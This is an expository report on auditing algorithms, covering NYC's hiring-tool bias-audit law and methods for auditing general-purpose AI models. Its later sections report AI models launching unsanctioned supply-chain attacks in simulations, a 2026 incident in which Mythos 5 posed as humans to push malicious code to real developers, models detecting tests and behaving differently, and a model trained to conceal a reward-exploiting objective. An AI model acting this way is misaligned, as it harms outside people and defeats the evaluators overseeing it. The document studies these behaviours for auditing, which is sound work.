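Pooling data from several employers produces a larger sample, but it can hide a problem at one of them. Suppose ten employers each assess 100 men and 100 women with the same tool. Nine of them select 20 men and 20 women each. The tenth, which is hiring for a different kind of job, selects 20 men and only 10 women, a ratio of 0.50. In the pooled data, 200 of 1,000 men and 190 of 1,000 women were selected, so the tenth employer can post a ratio of 0.95 on its website.

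Gerchick and colleagues found it was often impossible to tell how much of an employer's own data had gone into its audit. Reports on tools from the vendor HireVue, posted by the airline JetBlue, the drug maker Pfizer and others, seemed to contain results from the same underlying analyses. The rule may well permit this, but it means an applicant to one of these companies learns little about how that company uses the tool.

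When there are too few real records, the auditor may use test data instead. The department requires the summary to explain where the test data came from but has not said what they should look like. About 16% of the reports relied on test data. Some auditors generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, and in one audit the test data produced the same selection rate for every group. Random scores don't depend on the applicants or the hiring tool, so an audit based on them provides no information about the tool.

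### Who decides whether the law applies

These faults all appear in audits that employers published. Most employers have published no audit, and the law's scope makes it hard to know whether they were required to.

The statute covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the department's rule, a tool does this only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in another way. An employer that gives a CV-ranking product's score half the weight in its decisions therefore needs an audit, while one that uses the same product but gives the score 30% and two other criteria 35% each does not. Applicants have no way of seeing this difference. The law also does not cover tools that search a CV database for people to invite to apply, because those people have not yet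 applied.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues tested what job seekers could find by recruiting 155 Cornell University students to look up 391 employers in October and November 2023. The students spent up to half an hour on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages for a bias audit and the notice to applicants. They didn't apply for jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers sent only to applicants. The researchers then checked the students' findings. Consumer Reports wrote to the employers to ask what the students had missed, which turned up two more audits.

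In total, 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. Wright and colleagues do not treat the other employers as lawbreakers, because an employer without a posted audit may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool is out of scope, may never have heard of the law, or may have hidden its audit. They use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. Twenty-six employers replied to the letters, and 23 of them said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York.

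The sample mostly consists of employers that hire Cornell graduates, and shops or warehouses may behave differently. A longer search by Gerchick and colleagues still found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies, although more than 98% of those companies used software to track applicants, according to an industry report. Such software does not always score or rank people, so the true gap is smaller than these figures suggest, but nobody knows by how much.

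Of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine (2.3%) were below 0.80. The later study counted audits instead of individual ratios, and found that 53% had at least one low ratio. A full audit of one tool has about 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and fourteen for the combinations. If each had a 2.3% chance of being low, independently of the others, about four in ten audits would contain at least one low ratio.

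Even so, nine in 386 may be too good to represent all the tools in use. Groves and colleagues, in *Auditing Work* (2024), interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved with the law. Wright and colleagues heard from people in the audit industry that many tools, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several audit firms had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Such interviews cannot establish how common this is, and auditors benefit from the belief that tools need auditing. But employers do have a reason not to post a bad ratio, since it gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue for discrimination, and their lawyers may advise that breaking the audit law is the smaller risk.

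Auditors also told Groves and colleagues that they struggled to get the data they needed. The law places its duties on employers, but the vendor often holds the records and the model. Gerchick and colleagues cite the study as evidence that industry lobbying shaped the definition of the tools the law covers.

### Enforcement

The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for later ones. Each day an employer uses an unaudited tool is a separate violation, so Wright and colleagues calculate that an employer could owe at most $547,500 a year. That would matter to a small firm, but a large one would probably worry more about a discrimination suit.

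It would also have had little reason to expect a fine. When Gerchick and colleagues published their study in June 2025, they knew of no enforcement action under the law. That same month the department's commissioner at the time, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, and that the administration that enacted the law had given it no new resources to make up for this (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The department had not received many complaints, and it favoured an "education-first approach".

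In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's work on the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The auditors interviewed officials, read policies and records, and called the city's 311 helpline posing as people with complaints about hiring tools. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the test calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. The small number of complaints the department received is therefore weak evidence that employers were complying.

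The state auditors also repeated one of the department's own checks. The department had reviewed 32 companies with published audits, most likely the easiest cases to check, and found one problem. The state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the bias auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. No tribunal has ruled on these findings. The state auditors also reported that the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which had offered expertise. The 32 companies came from lists, compiled by Cornell researchers and the ACLU, of employers that had published something, so the comparison does not show how many other employers failed to publish a required audit.

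According to Timko and Schmidt, who work for DCI Consulting, a firm that sells bias audits, the department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted ten of the thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. Among other things, it agreed to track complaints properly, check whether companies renew their audits each year, and ask for interviews and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to investigate why there were so few complaints, set up a process for finding violations without them, or look into all 17 potential violations. Those refusals matter because applicants usually can't tell whether an employer has used a tool the law covers.

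### The case for the law

Local Law 144 is a disclosure law, and some criticism faults it for lacking things its drafters deliberately left out. As Wright and colleagues reconstruct the idea, applicants would avoid employers with biased tools, employers would demand better ones from vendors, and anti-discrimination agencies would have figures to act on. Bodies such as the city's Commission on Human Rights would still be responsible for judging discrimination.

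The arithmetic partly supports that choice. A ban on every tool with a ratio below 0.80 would include many even-handed tools with small groups of applicants, and employers could often avoid it by pooling their data or choosing more favorable test data. Because the ratio shifts so easily, it is better used as a reason to ask questions than as a pass mark.

In *Artificially Inevitable* (2026), the New York City Public Advocate, the city's elected watchdog, calls the law the first of its kind in the nation. Wright and colleagues found no earlier law anywhere that required bias audits of commercial algorithms. Before 2023, outsiders had almost no figures on how hiring software treated different groups. Gerchick and colleagues could criticise 116 audits because the law made employers publish them, and they have released the combined results for others to use.

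Disclosure only works if people see what is disclosed, but trained students who searched for half an hour often failed to find an audit or a notice. The department keeps no central collection, and some employers replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address, so the old figures disappeared. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Applicants who do find a report seldom learn enough from it to decide whether to apply, and they may have no alternative to the tool.

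### What changed in 2026

Enforcement looks likely to get tougher. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm's November advice to clients, says the department has more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. It lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. In an autumn speech, Levine stressed enforcing existing laws on AI, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees.

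More inspectors could address many of the problems researchers have found. In 86% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date the employer began using the tool, which the law requires employers to publish. An inspector can check for that date in a few minutes. An inspector can also spot a ratio above 1, or ask an employer that claims its tool is out of scope to show how recruiters weigh the scores.

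Inspectors cannot object to an audit that reports a ratio of 1.00 at the median when the top of the ranking is lopsided, because the audit follows the rule. The use of the median and the narrow reading of "substantially assist" both come from the department's rule, not the statute, so the department could propose changes to them without waiting for the city council. A ban on using a tool that discriminates would be a different kind of law. Illinois has had one since January 2026, when amendments to its Human Rights Act prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

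## How general-purpose models are tested in an audit

A bias audit of a hiring tool can produce a single ratio because the tool either selects or rejects each person, and the auditor can count both outcomes. A general-purpose model may draft a contract for one customer, write software for another and answer a third customer's medical questions. These uses have no common outcome to count, and nobody knows in advance how often people will ask for each. An average score over a thousand varied requests would depend mostly on which requests the auditor picked.

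Even a score for one broad trait can hide differences between specific behaviours. In an automated test, Anthropic found slightly more bad behaviour overall in its model Mythos 5.1 than in its Opus 5. Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more likely to help people misuse it and to accept claims of authorisation that it could not verify. But it was less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task. A bank worried about fraud and a software firm worried about unfinished work would care about different parts of that result.

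An auditor of such a model therefore starts from a specific claim and chooses a test that could prove it wrong.

### Dangerous capabilities

A developer may claim that its model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack or help a novice make a biological weapon. Testers check such claims by giving the model tasks that a dangerous model could do and counting how often it succeeds. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, uses "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a practice system and retrieve hidden data. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. AISI later found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at them.

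The model passes if its success rate stays below a threshold, so the result depends heavily on how hard testers try to get its best performance, which they call "elicitation". If they allow too few attempts, supply poor tools or leave safety filters on, the model may fail at something it can actually do. AISI capped attempts at 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) in one set of tests and at 50 million in the expert-level tests. A pass under the lower cap would be weak evidence about what the model could do for an attacker who can pay for 50 million tokens. A success is harder to dispute, because the model did the task.

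A pass can also go out of date quickly. AISI runs "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks where the model has to chain many steps together. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview solved one range in 6 of 10 attempts and another in 3 of 10. No model had completed the second range before, and Mythos Preview had launched only a month earlier. The result shows that the model can complete the second range, but ten attempts give only a rough estimate of how often, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65%.

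### Safeguards

When a model has a dangerous capability, the developer usually claims that safeguards keep people from using it. These include training the model to refuse, filters that block requests or answers, and monitoring that alerts staff. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, describes adversarial testing, in which outsiders try to get past the safeguards as a malicious user might. The testers record how many attempts get harmful help from the model, how much work each attempt took, and whether the monitoring detected it.

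A pass means that these testers did not get past the model's safeguards with the time and access they had. The auditor cannot estimate a failure rate for ordinary use from this result, because attackers do not choose their requests at random. Someone who finds a request that works can repeat it and tell others. The report should therefore state how skilled the testers were and how many hours they spent.

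A good result for one safeguard may not apply to another. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Anthropic believes that the safeguards on its public model, Fable 5, would have immediately flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in AISI's July test if AISI had switched them on. Anthropic also has an offline monitor that reviews records of what a model did. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and four colleagues, all at AISI, note that this monitor would probably have missed an earlier incident because the model's written reasoning made its actions look justified.

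### Behaviour in simulated work

Other claims are about what a model tends to do, for instance that it stays within the limits of its task. To test such a claim, the auditor gives the model an invented task and records whether it exceeds those limits.

AISI built such a test from 100 cybersecurity scenarios. Each gave the model a target it was allowed to attack and a summary of earlier attempts that had failed. Another AI model simulated the response to every command, so nothing reached the real internet. AISI measured how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to someone other than the permitted target, such as a volunteer who maintains free software. This is a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker reaches a target through software the target relies on.

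AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) covers a test of OpenAI's model before its public release. Järviniemi and colleagues then compared eight models:

| Model | Developer | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% |
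| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% |

In an audit, a pass would mean that the rate in these scenarios stayed under a limit set beforehand. The auditor would still have to read the transcripts, because the two models with a rate of zero got there for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside its task. GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because of practical obstacles, and Järviniemi and colleagues warn that it might attack more often where attacking is easier. The 8% for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, because in 153 of its 200 runs the model reached the limit on how much text it can handle before the test was over.

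### Re-running the developer's tests

Developers publish many test results in a "system card", a report that accompanies a new model. An auditor can repeat some of these tests with the same prompts and scoring on a nearly identical version of the model. The Frontier Model Forum says assessors mostly choose to repeat results that are surprising, critical for safety or close to a threshold. If the numbers match, the developer's result is reproducible, though the test itself may still be a bad one.

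Some of the errors this can catch are mundane. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected its system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The card described a change in how Anthropic graded one benchmark, but the published scores came from runs that did not yet include it. An auditor who followed the description might have got different scores and asked why.

A model's answers vary from run to run, so the auditor has to decide in advance how far a repeat test can differ from the developer's result and still count as a match. Suppose the danger threshold is a 20% success rate. The developer reports 18 successes in 100 attempts, and the auditor gets 24 in 100. Chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to about 11 percentage points, so this 6-point gap gives the auditor no reason to doubt the developer's count. But the combined success rate is 21%, so the results no longer support the claim that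 the model falls below the threshold.

Developers may also be unwilling to share everything needed to re-run a test. The Frontier Model Forum notes that some test methods could reveal sensitive capabilities or company secrets.

### Rare failures

A safety test often ends without a single failure, and people tend to read too much into that. If a model fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance has dropped to 5%:

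(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 3,000 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. A model that fails once in a thousand uses would still pass all 3,000 trials about one time in twenty, and it would fail about 1,000 times in a million uses. Lowering the bound to one failure in a million would require roughly three million clean trials.

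The formula assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Opus 5.5 made no attempts in 300 runs of the AISI test, which gives an upper bound of 1%. But AISI ran each of the 100 scenarios three times. If the scenario largely determines what the model does, the repeats add little information and the bound is closer to 3/100, or 3%. Both figures apply only to AISI's invented scenarios, and customers' work may lead to attempts more or less often. Mythos 5.1 made one attempt in 300 runs, a difference from Opus 5.5 that could easily be due to chance.

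Average scores can hide unreliability too. Two quite different models could both score 97% on a test that gives them one try at each question. One always fails the same 3% of questions, so it would still score 97% if it had to get each question right five times in a row. The other has a 3% chance of failing any question on any try, so it would score only about 86% on that stricter test. A customer can learn to avoid the kinds of questions the first model fails, but the second could fail on any question.

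The kind of score an auditor needs depends on the claim being tested. For a dangerous capability, the model's best performance matters, because an attacker may need only one success in ten attempts. If the claim is that people can rely on a product, the consistency of its performance matters more.

### Construct validity

A test has construct validity if it measures what the claim is about. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a test on dangerous germs, which may measure general knowledge of microbiology more than the ability to make a weapon. Similarly, a capture-the-flag challenge may reward skill at puzzles more than at attacking real systems. AISI acknowledges that even its expert-level challenges test skills in isolation, whereas a real attacker must link dozens of steps across several machines. It uses cyber ranges for that reason.

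If a test has poor construct validity, meaning it doesn't measure what it is supposed to measure, re-running it only reproduces an irrelevant result. The auditor has to ask what a model could get wrong in the real world while doing well on the test, and the reverse. Answering that takes someone who knows the subject, such as a biologist for a test about germs.

The problem gets worse as models improve. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on Anthropic's system card for those models, argues that the company's checks for its higher thresholds on chemical and biological weapons and on autonomy have become "largely vibe checks". Models keep getting top marks on the formal tests, so Anthropic adds expert exercises and trials of how much the model helps people, then makes a judgement. That judgement may well be more valid than a saturated test, but an outside auditor will find it harder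 to repeat.

Some claims are too broad for any set of tests to support. Redwood Research quotes Anthropic's conclusion from April 2026 that Mythos Preview "does not possess any unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk". An auditor can look for particular bad tendencies and report not finding them, but it is much harder to support a claim about tendencies that nobody has thought to test for.

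### Evaluation awareness

A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently as a result. If it treats its surroundings as simulated, it may do things it wouldn't do to real people, so the test exaggerates the danger. The test understates the danger if the model treats the situation as a check on its conduct and behaves better than it would in normal use.

Järviniemi and colleagues searched the models' written reasoning for both suspicions. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that the responses to its commands were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24% of runs, and the other models in fewer than 10%. GPT-6 Astra's attack rate of 32% is therefore hard to interpret, although the attacks still broke its instructions.

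Mythos 5 suggested in only 2% of runs that the test might be about its conduct, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the test was for, it recognised the purpose 45% of the time. Anthropic's newer models suspected a test of their conduct much more often, and they also attacked far less. The fall in attacks from Mythos 5 to Opus 5.5 could therefore come from better behaviour, better recognition of tests or both. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limit of the company's own assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

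These figures are based on what the models wrote, and a model may notice that it is being tested without saying so in writing. Inspecting a model's internal workings might reveal more, if the developer allows it.

Models sometimes think they are in a simulation when they are doing real work. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's figure of 0.76% for its internal use. They advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model had reasoned that nothing was real. Good behaviour is weaker evidence if the model suspected a test, so an auditor who reports a pass should also report how often the model suspected it was being tested.

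### The July 2026 test of Claude Mythos 5

In late July 2026 AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an older one. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models, including 43 with Mythos 5. AISI wanted to measure the most the models could do, so it gave them open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters, both common practice at the time.

On 28 July AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour, then read through them. In ten runs, a model had acted against real people or organisations outside the test. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the ten runs to Mythos 5.

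In the worst run, the instructions mistakenly prohibited the intended solution. Bot Mutiny, summarising Anthropic's account, says that Mythos 5 tried permitted methods first and failed. It then found that a machine in the test network contacted GitHub, a code-sharing site, and tried to plant malware in a project there for the machine to download. The project's developers had nothing to do with the test. Mythos 5 opened an account, submitted a malicious change and emailed the maintainers while posing as a human. An outside developer ran some of its code in a secure environment and warned them. Mythos 5 then created another false identity to vouch for the change, and was still urging the maintainers to accept it when it used up its token allowance. They never accepted the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

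The faulty instructions explain only part of the behaviour, because AISI saw similar behaviour in some runs with correct instructions. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left public messages on GitHub for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. Nine in 43 is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 behaves this way.

Capture-the-flag tests score whether a model gets the flag, but not how it treats people outside the test. When Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers during a UK cyber test, general network monitoring detected it, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. AISI has since scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour it might have missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

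### Where the two examiners agree and differ

AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses on 23 October. AISI had designed the test and Anthropic had trained the model, so neither was disinterested. AISI conceded that its set-up partly enabled the behaviour. Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty" and said it had never seen such manipulation of real people in an earlier incident or internal test.

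Both replayed the worst run with simulated responses. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic restarted the run at different points. From early points, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, but in 13% when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to note that real people might be harmed. Once the attack was under way, Mythos 5 stopped by itself in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when the edited transcript showed that the developers were real. Anthropic suggests that the model builds up a kind of "momentum".

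AISI replayed the run from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious change. In long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far, and AISI added up to 16 clarifications to that summary, such as that the maintainer was a real person. With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 still continued the attack in 25 of 25 replays. Adding a section that told it not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25.

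The two sets of figures are compatible. By the 3/n rule, zero stops in 25 replays is consistent with a true stopping rate of up to about 12%, and Anthropic's 5% is within that range. Anthropic's large effect came from an earlier edit, made before the attack had begun.

AISI also questioned Mythos 5 separately. After about four clarifications, the model usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it continued the attack when AISI let it resume the task. An auditor who had tested its values with a questionnaire would have passed it. Järviniemi and colleagues found fifteen kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers about whether the maintainer was real, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 treated a file written for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was not human, though many human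 programmers keep such files. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded the model for reaching conclusions that let it finish the task.

Momentum and motivated reasoning could both contribute, and Järviniemi and colleagues say Anthropic found a similar bias when it analysed other incidents. The disagreement over why newer models began the attack less often matters more for an audit. In Anthropic's replays, they did so between 0% and 13% of the time. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed. AISI also saw a large drop but does not attribute it to training, because the newer models were more aware of being tested.

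AISI's caution seems right on this evidence. The comparison has another weakness, which Anthropic acknowledges. The newer models were continuing another model's transcript, so they may have behaved differently than they would in their own runs. AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, for independent review. AISI says that to test its explanation properly, it would need information it doesn't have about how Anthropic trained the model.

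## What access an auditor gets and how sure the conclusion can be

An auditor's conclusions depend on what the auditee gives them access to, which can range from the public product alone to the model's internal workings, the company's records and its staff. Auditors often have incomplete information. AISI, for example, lacked information about Anthropic's training.

An auditor usually needs less access to find a fault than to rule one out. An outsider who gets a hiring tool to score the same CV lower under a woman's name has shown, without any documents, that the tool can do this. To conclude that the tool doesn't do it in other cases, an auditor needs many tests or some understanding of why the tool behaves as it does.

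### Auditing without the company's help

In 2017 Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial products that guess a person's sex from a photograph, and they reported the results in *Gender Shades* (2018). The products were from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++. Without access to the code or training data, the researchers sent in pictures, as any software developer using the services could, and recorded the answers.

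Two existing collections of test photographs consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people (80% and 86%). The researchers therefore made their own from portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries, and a dermatologist assigned the final skin types. The products were right 88% to 94% of the time overall, but they misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The collection had about 270 darker-skinned women, so chance could shift the error rate for that group by roughly six percentage points either way, far too little to explain the gap.

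The companies received the results in December 2017, and the public learned their names in February 2018. In August 2018, *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test and added products from Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Errors on darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Same group, August 2018 | Errors on lighter-skinned men, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
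| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | 0.0% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | 0.0% |

All three companies in the original study had released new versions, and their products improved most for the group with the most errors. Publicity probably helped. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is some evidence for this, but nobody had tested those two in 2017, so they may have been improving as well. The researchers had not shared their photographs with any company, which makes it less likely that the companies had tuned their products to the test.

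IBM ran its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, compared with 17.0% in the table. It counted only answers in which its product was at least 99% confident. Both figures can be correct, and an outside auditor cannot make a company adopt the stricter criterion.

The companies suggested that unrepresentative training data had caused the errors, but outsiders could not check this. The improvement was also little evidence of how the technology performed in other uses. In 2019 NIST tested 189 face recognition algorithms on a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

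### Legal risk and safe harbours

People who test a product without permission may breach its terms of service. In the United States, they may also risk prosecution or a lawsuit under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Buolamwini and Gebru limited this risk by using the products much as developers were meant to use them. Researchers who create fake user accounts, a design that Sandvig and colleagues described, face more risk. Companies can also close an account or publicly attack the research. In *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (2019), Buolamwini told a committee of the US House of Representatives that she had met "corporate hostility" after publishing evidence of bias in an AI product.

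The problem is worse for general-purpose models. Someone who wants to know whether a chatbot will help write malware has to ask it for malware, and the developer forbids such requests. A researcher who does this two hundred times looks much like a criminal to the developer's monitoring staff.

A safe harbour is a promise, in law or from a company, not to punish people who test a product in good faith and follow certain conditions. Brundage and colleagues recommend "targeted" safe harbours that protect only auditors and researchers who follow established best practices. They also want to avoid a liability gap, in which no one is liable for harm a test causes. Such a safe harbour might protect a researcher who reported a flaw privately, but would not protect one who published customers' conversations.

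The case for a safe harbour seems strong, because legal threats mostly deter careful people, and criminals ignore the terms of service. But the two are hard to tell apart while a test is running. A developer could ask researchers to register first, but it would then know which accounts belonged to testers and could treat them differently. A safe harbour also only removes a penalty for looking at what was already visible, whereas EU law gives some researchers a right to see large platforms' internal data.

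### What queries alone can establish

An auditor with black-box access can send a system any input and see the output, but nothing else. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare this to crash-testing a car. An auditor who also has the model's weights can examine how the model works internally.

Cen and Alur regard black-box access as the minimum for a meaningful audit because it provides evidence about the actual model. An auditor might instead receive the training data, a description of the training procedure, or the model's "skeleton" (its structure without the weights). None of these determines how the finished model behaves. Two models trained on the same data can differ in accuracy and fairness because their developers made different choices elsewhere, so an auditor who has seen only the data can't tell which model the company is selling.

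Queries have practical advantages too. An auditor can use the same tests on products that work in quite different ways, can try situations that have not yet arisen in real use, and learns few trade secrets. Cen and Alur add that a firm's human recruiters could behave better than usual if an auditor asked them to judge test applications, whereas an AI system's answers are sure to match its behaviour in practice. That was a reasonable claim about a CV-scoring program, but it is less safe for the newest general-purpose models, which can sometimes detect that they are being tested.

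Even with unlimited queries, someone has to decide how much evidence is enough. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical hypothesis test, which starts with a presumption and rejects it only when the evidence would be very unlikely if it were true. They compare this to the burden of proof in court. To see how much the presumption matters, suppose a model is allowed to give harmful answers to at most 5% of a certain type of request. The auditor sends 100 such requests and accepts a 5% risk of wrongly rejecting the presumption.

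- If the auditor presumes that the model complies, it fails only with ten or more harmful answers, because a model exactly at the limit would give nine or more about 6% of the time.
- If the auditor presumes that the model breaks the limit, it passes only with no more than one harmful answer.

With two to nine harmful answers, the result therefore depends only on who has the burden of proof. The auditor can narrow this range by sending more requests. With 10,000 requests, it runs only from about 4.6% to 5.4% of answers. A developer that limits the number of requests therefore makes the burden of proof more important, and a law that requires an audit should specify who bears it.

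More queries don't help with failures that the auditor never thinks to look for. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, point out that a model accepts so many inputs that auditors have to guess which ones matter. If a model behaves badly only when a request contains a rare phrase, an auditor who doesn't know the phrase could test it for years without finding the problem. Black-box auditors also can't examine the parts of a product separately. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, they can't tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked the answer. The difference matters because someone who stole the model's weights could run it without the filter.

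### Looking inside the model

With grey-box access, the auditor sees some of the model's internal workings, often the probability it gives to each possible next word. If a model refuses a request but gives a 30% chance to a word that would have begun a helpful answer, the refusal is fragile, and an auditor who saw only the refusal would not know that.

White-box access lets an auditor inspect everything in the model, including its weights and activations (the numbers it computes while handling a request), and change the model. Casper and colleagues describe three main uses for this access.

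Auditors with access to a model's internals can search for failures more efficiently by calculating gradients, which show how a small change to the input would affect the output. They can then change the input step by step until the model fails. The advantage is large for image models. Gradients are harder to use with language models because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed by tiny amounts, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some black-box methods compete with gradient-based ones there. They still want auditors to use both, because the two tend to find different failures.

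Auditors can also study how the model represents information. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter users by adapting its answers to their politics. A black-box auditor could try many conversations and report finding no flattery, while a white-box auditor could check whether anything in the activations distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones. If nothing did, the model could hardly be adapting to the difference. This reasoning is sound, but the check would seldom rule out flattery in a modern chatbot, which has to represent what users say about themselves to hold a conversation. Finding that information in the activations doesn't prove that the model uses it to flatter them.

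The last use is fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on chosen examples. Developers often train a model to refuse dangerous requests without removing the underlying knowledge, and fine-tuning on a small number of examples can undo the refusals. An auditor with permission to fine-tune the model can find out what it could do for someone who stole it, or for a customer the developer allows to adapt it.

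### Documents, data and staff

Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box" access to mean access to information about how a company built and uses its system, such as code, training data, internal test results and design records. Full access to the model's weights does not give an auditor any of this information.

These records help the auditor decide what to test. If the company's staff have already tried 5,000 requests about explosives and none about poisons, the auditor should begin with poisons. Inspecting the training data can reveal faults directly. Researchers have found hateful material and images of child abuse in widely used datasets.

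Auditors can also use records to find a bad decision before anyone notices its effects. Cen and Alur recall that around 2017 Facebook's ranking system gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". This promoted emotional posts, and the company's data scientists later found that posts with angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public heard of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had read the ranking formula in 2017 could at least have asked why emoji reactions were weighted so heavily.

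Intent also matters because the law often treats a deliberate act differently from a mistake. Queries can show that a tool disadvantages older applicants, but an email or an interview is more likely to show that someone at the company knew. Interviews can also reveal whether staff follow the written procedures.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur accept that queries are not always sufficient, and Casper and colleagues accept that they are useful. They differ on how much access beyond queries auditors should get by default. Cen and Alur think full access to the development process is often unnecessary, partly because nobody can design a separate audit for every system. Casper and colleagues, some of whom work for Apollo Research, a company that evaluates models, want deeper access whenever the stakes call for close scrutiny. Cen and Alur's view is more practical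 for thousands of hiring tools, but less convincing for a handful of frontier models, each of which can justify its own audit.

### Experiments with planted faults

Researchers can measure how well auditors do by planting a fault in a model and asking them to find it without telling them what it is. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in how it was scored and to conceal this objective when questioned. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective.

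This experiment shows that skilled people can find a model's hidden objective even when the model's answers deny it. But it had only one model and four teams, too few to measure how much each kind of access helps. It also included no models without a hidden objective, so it couldn't show how often auditors would wrongly report one.

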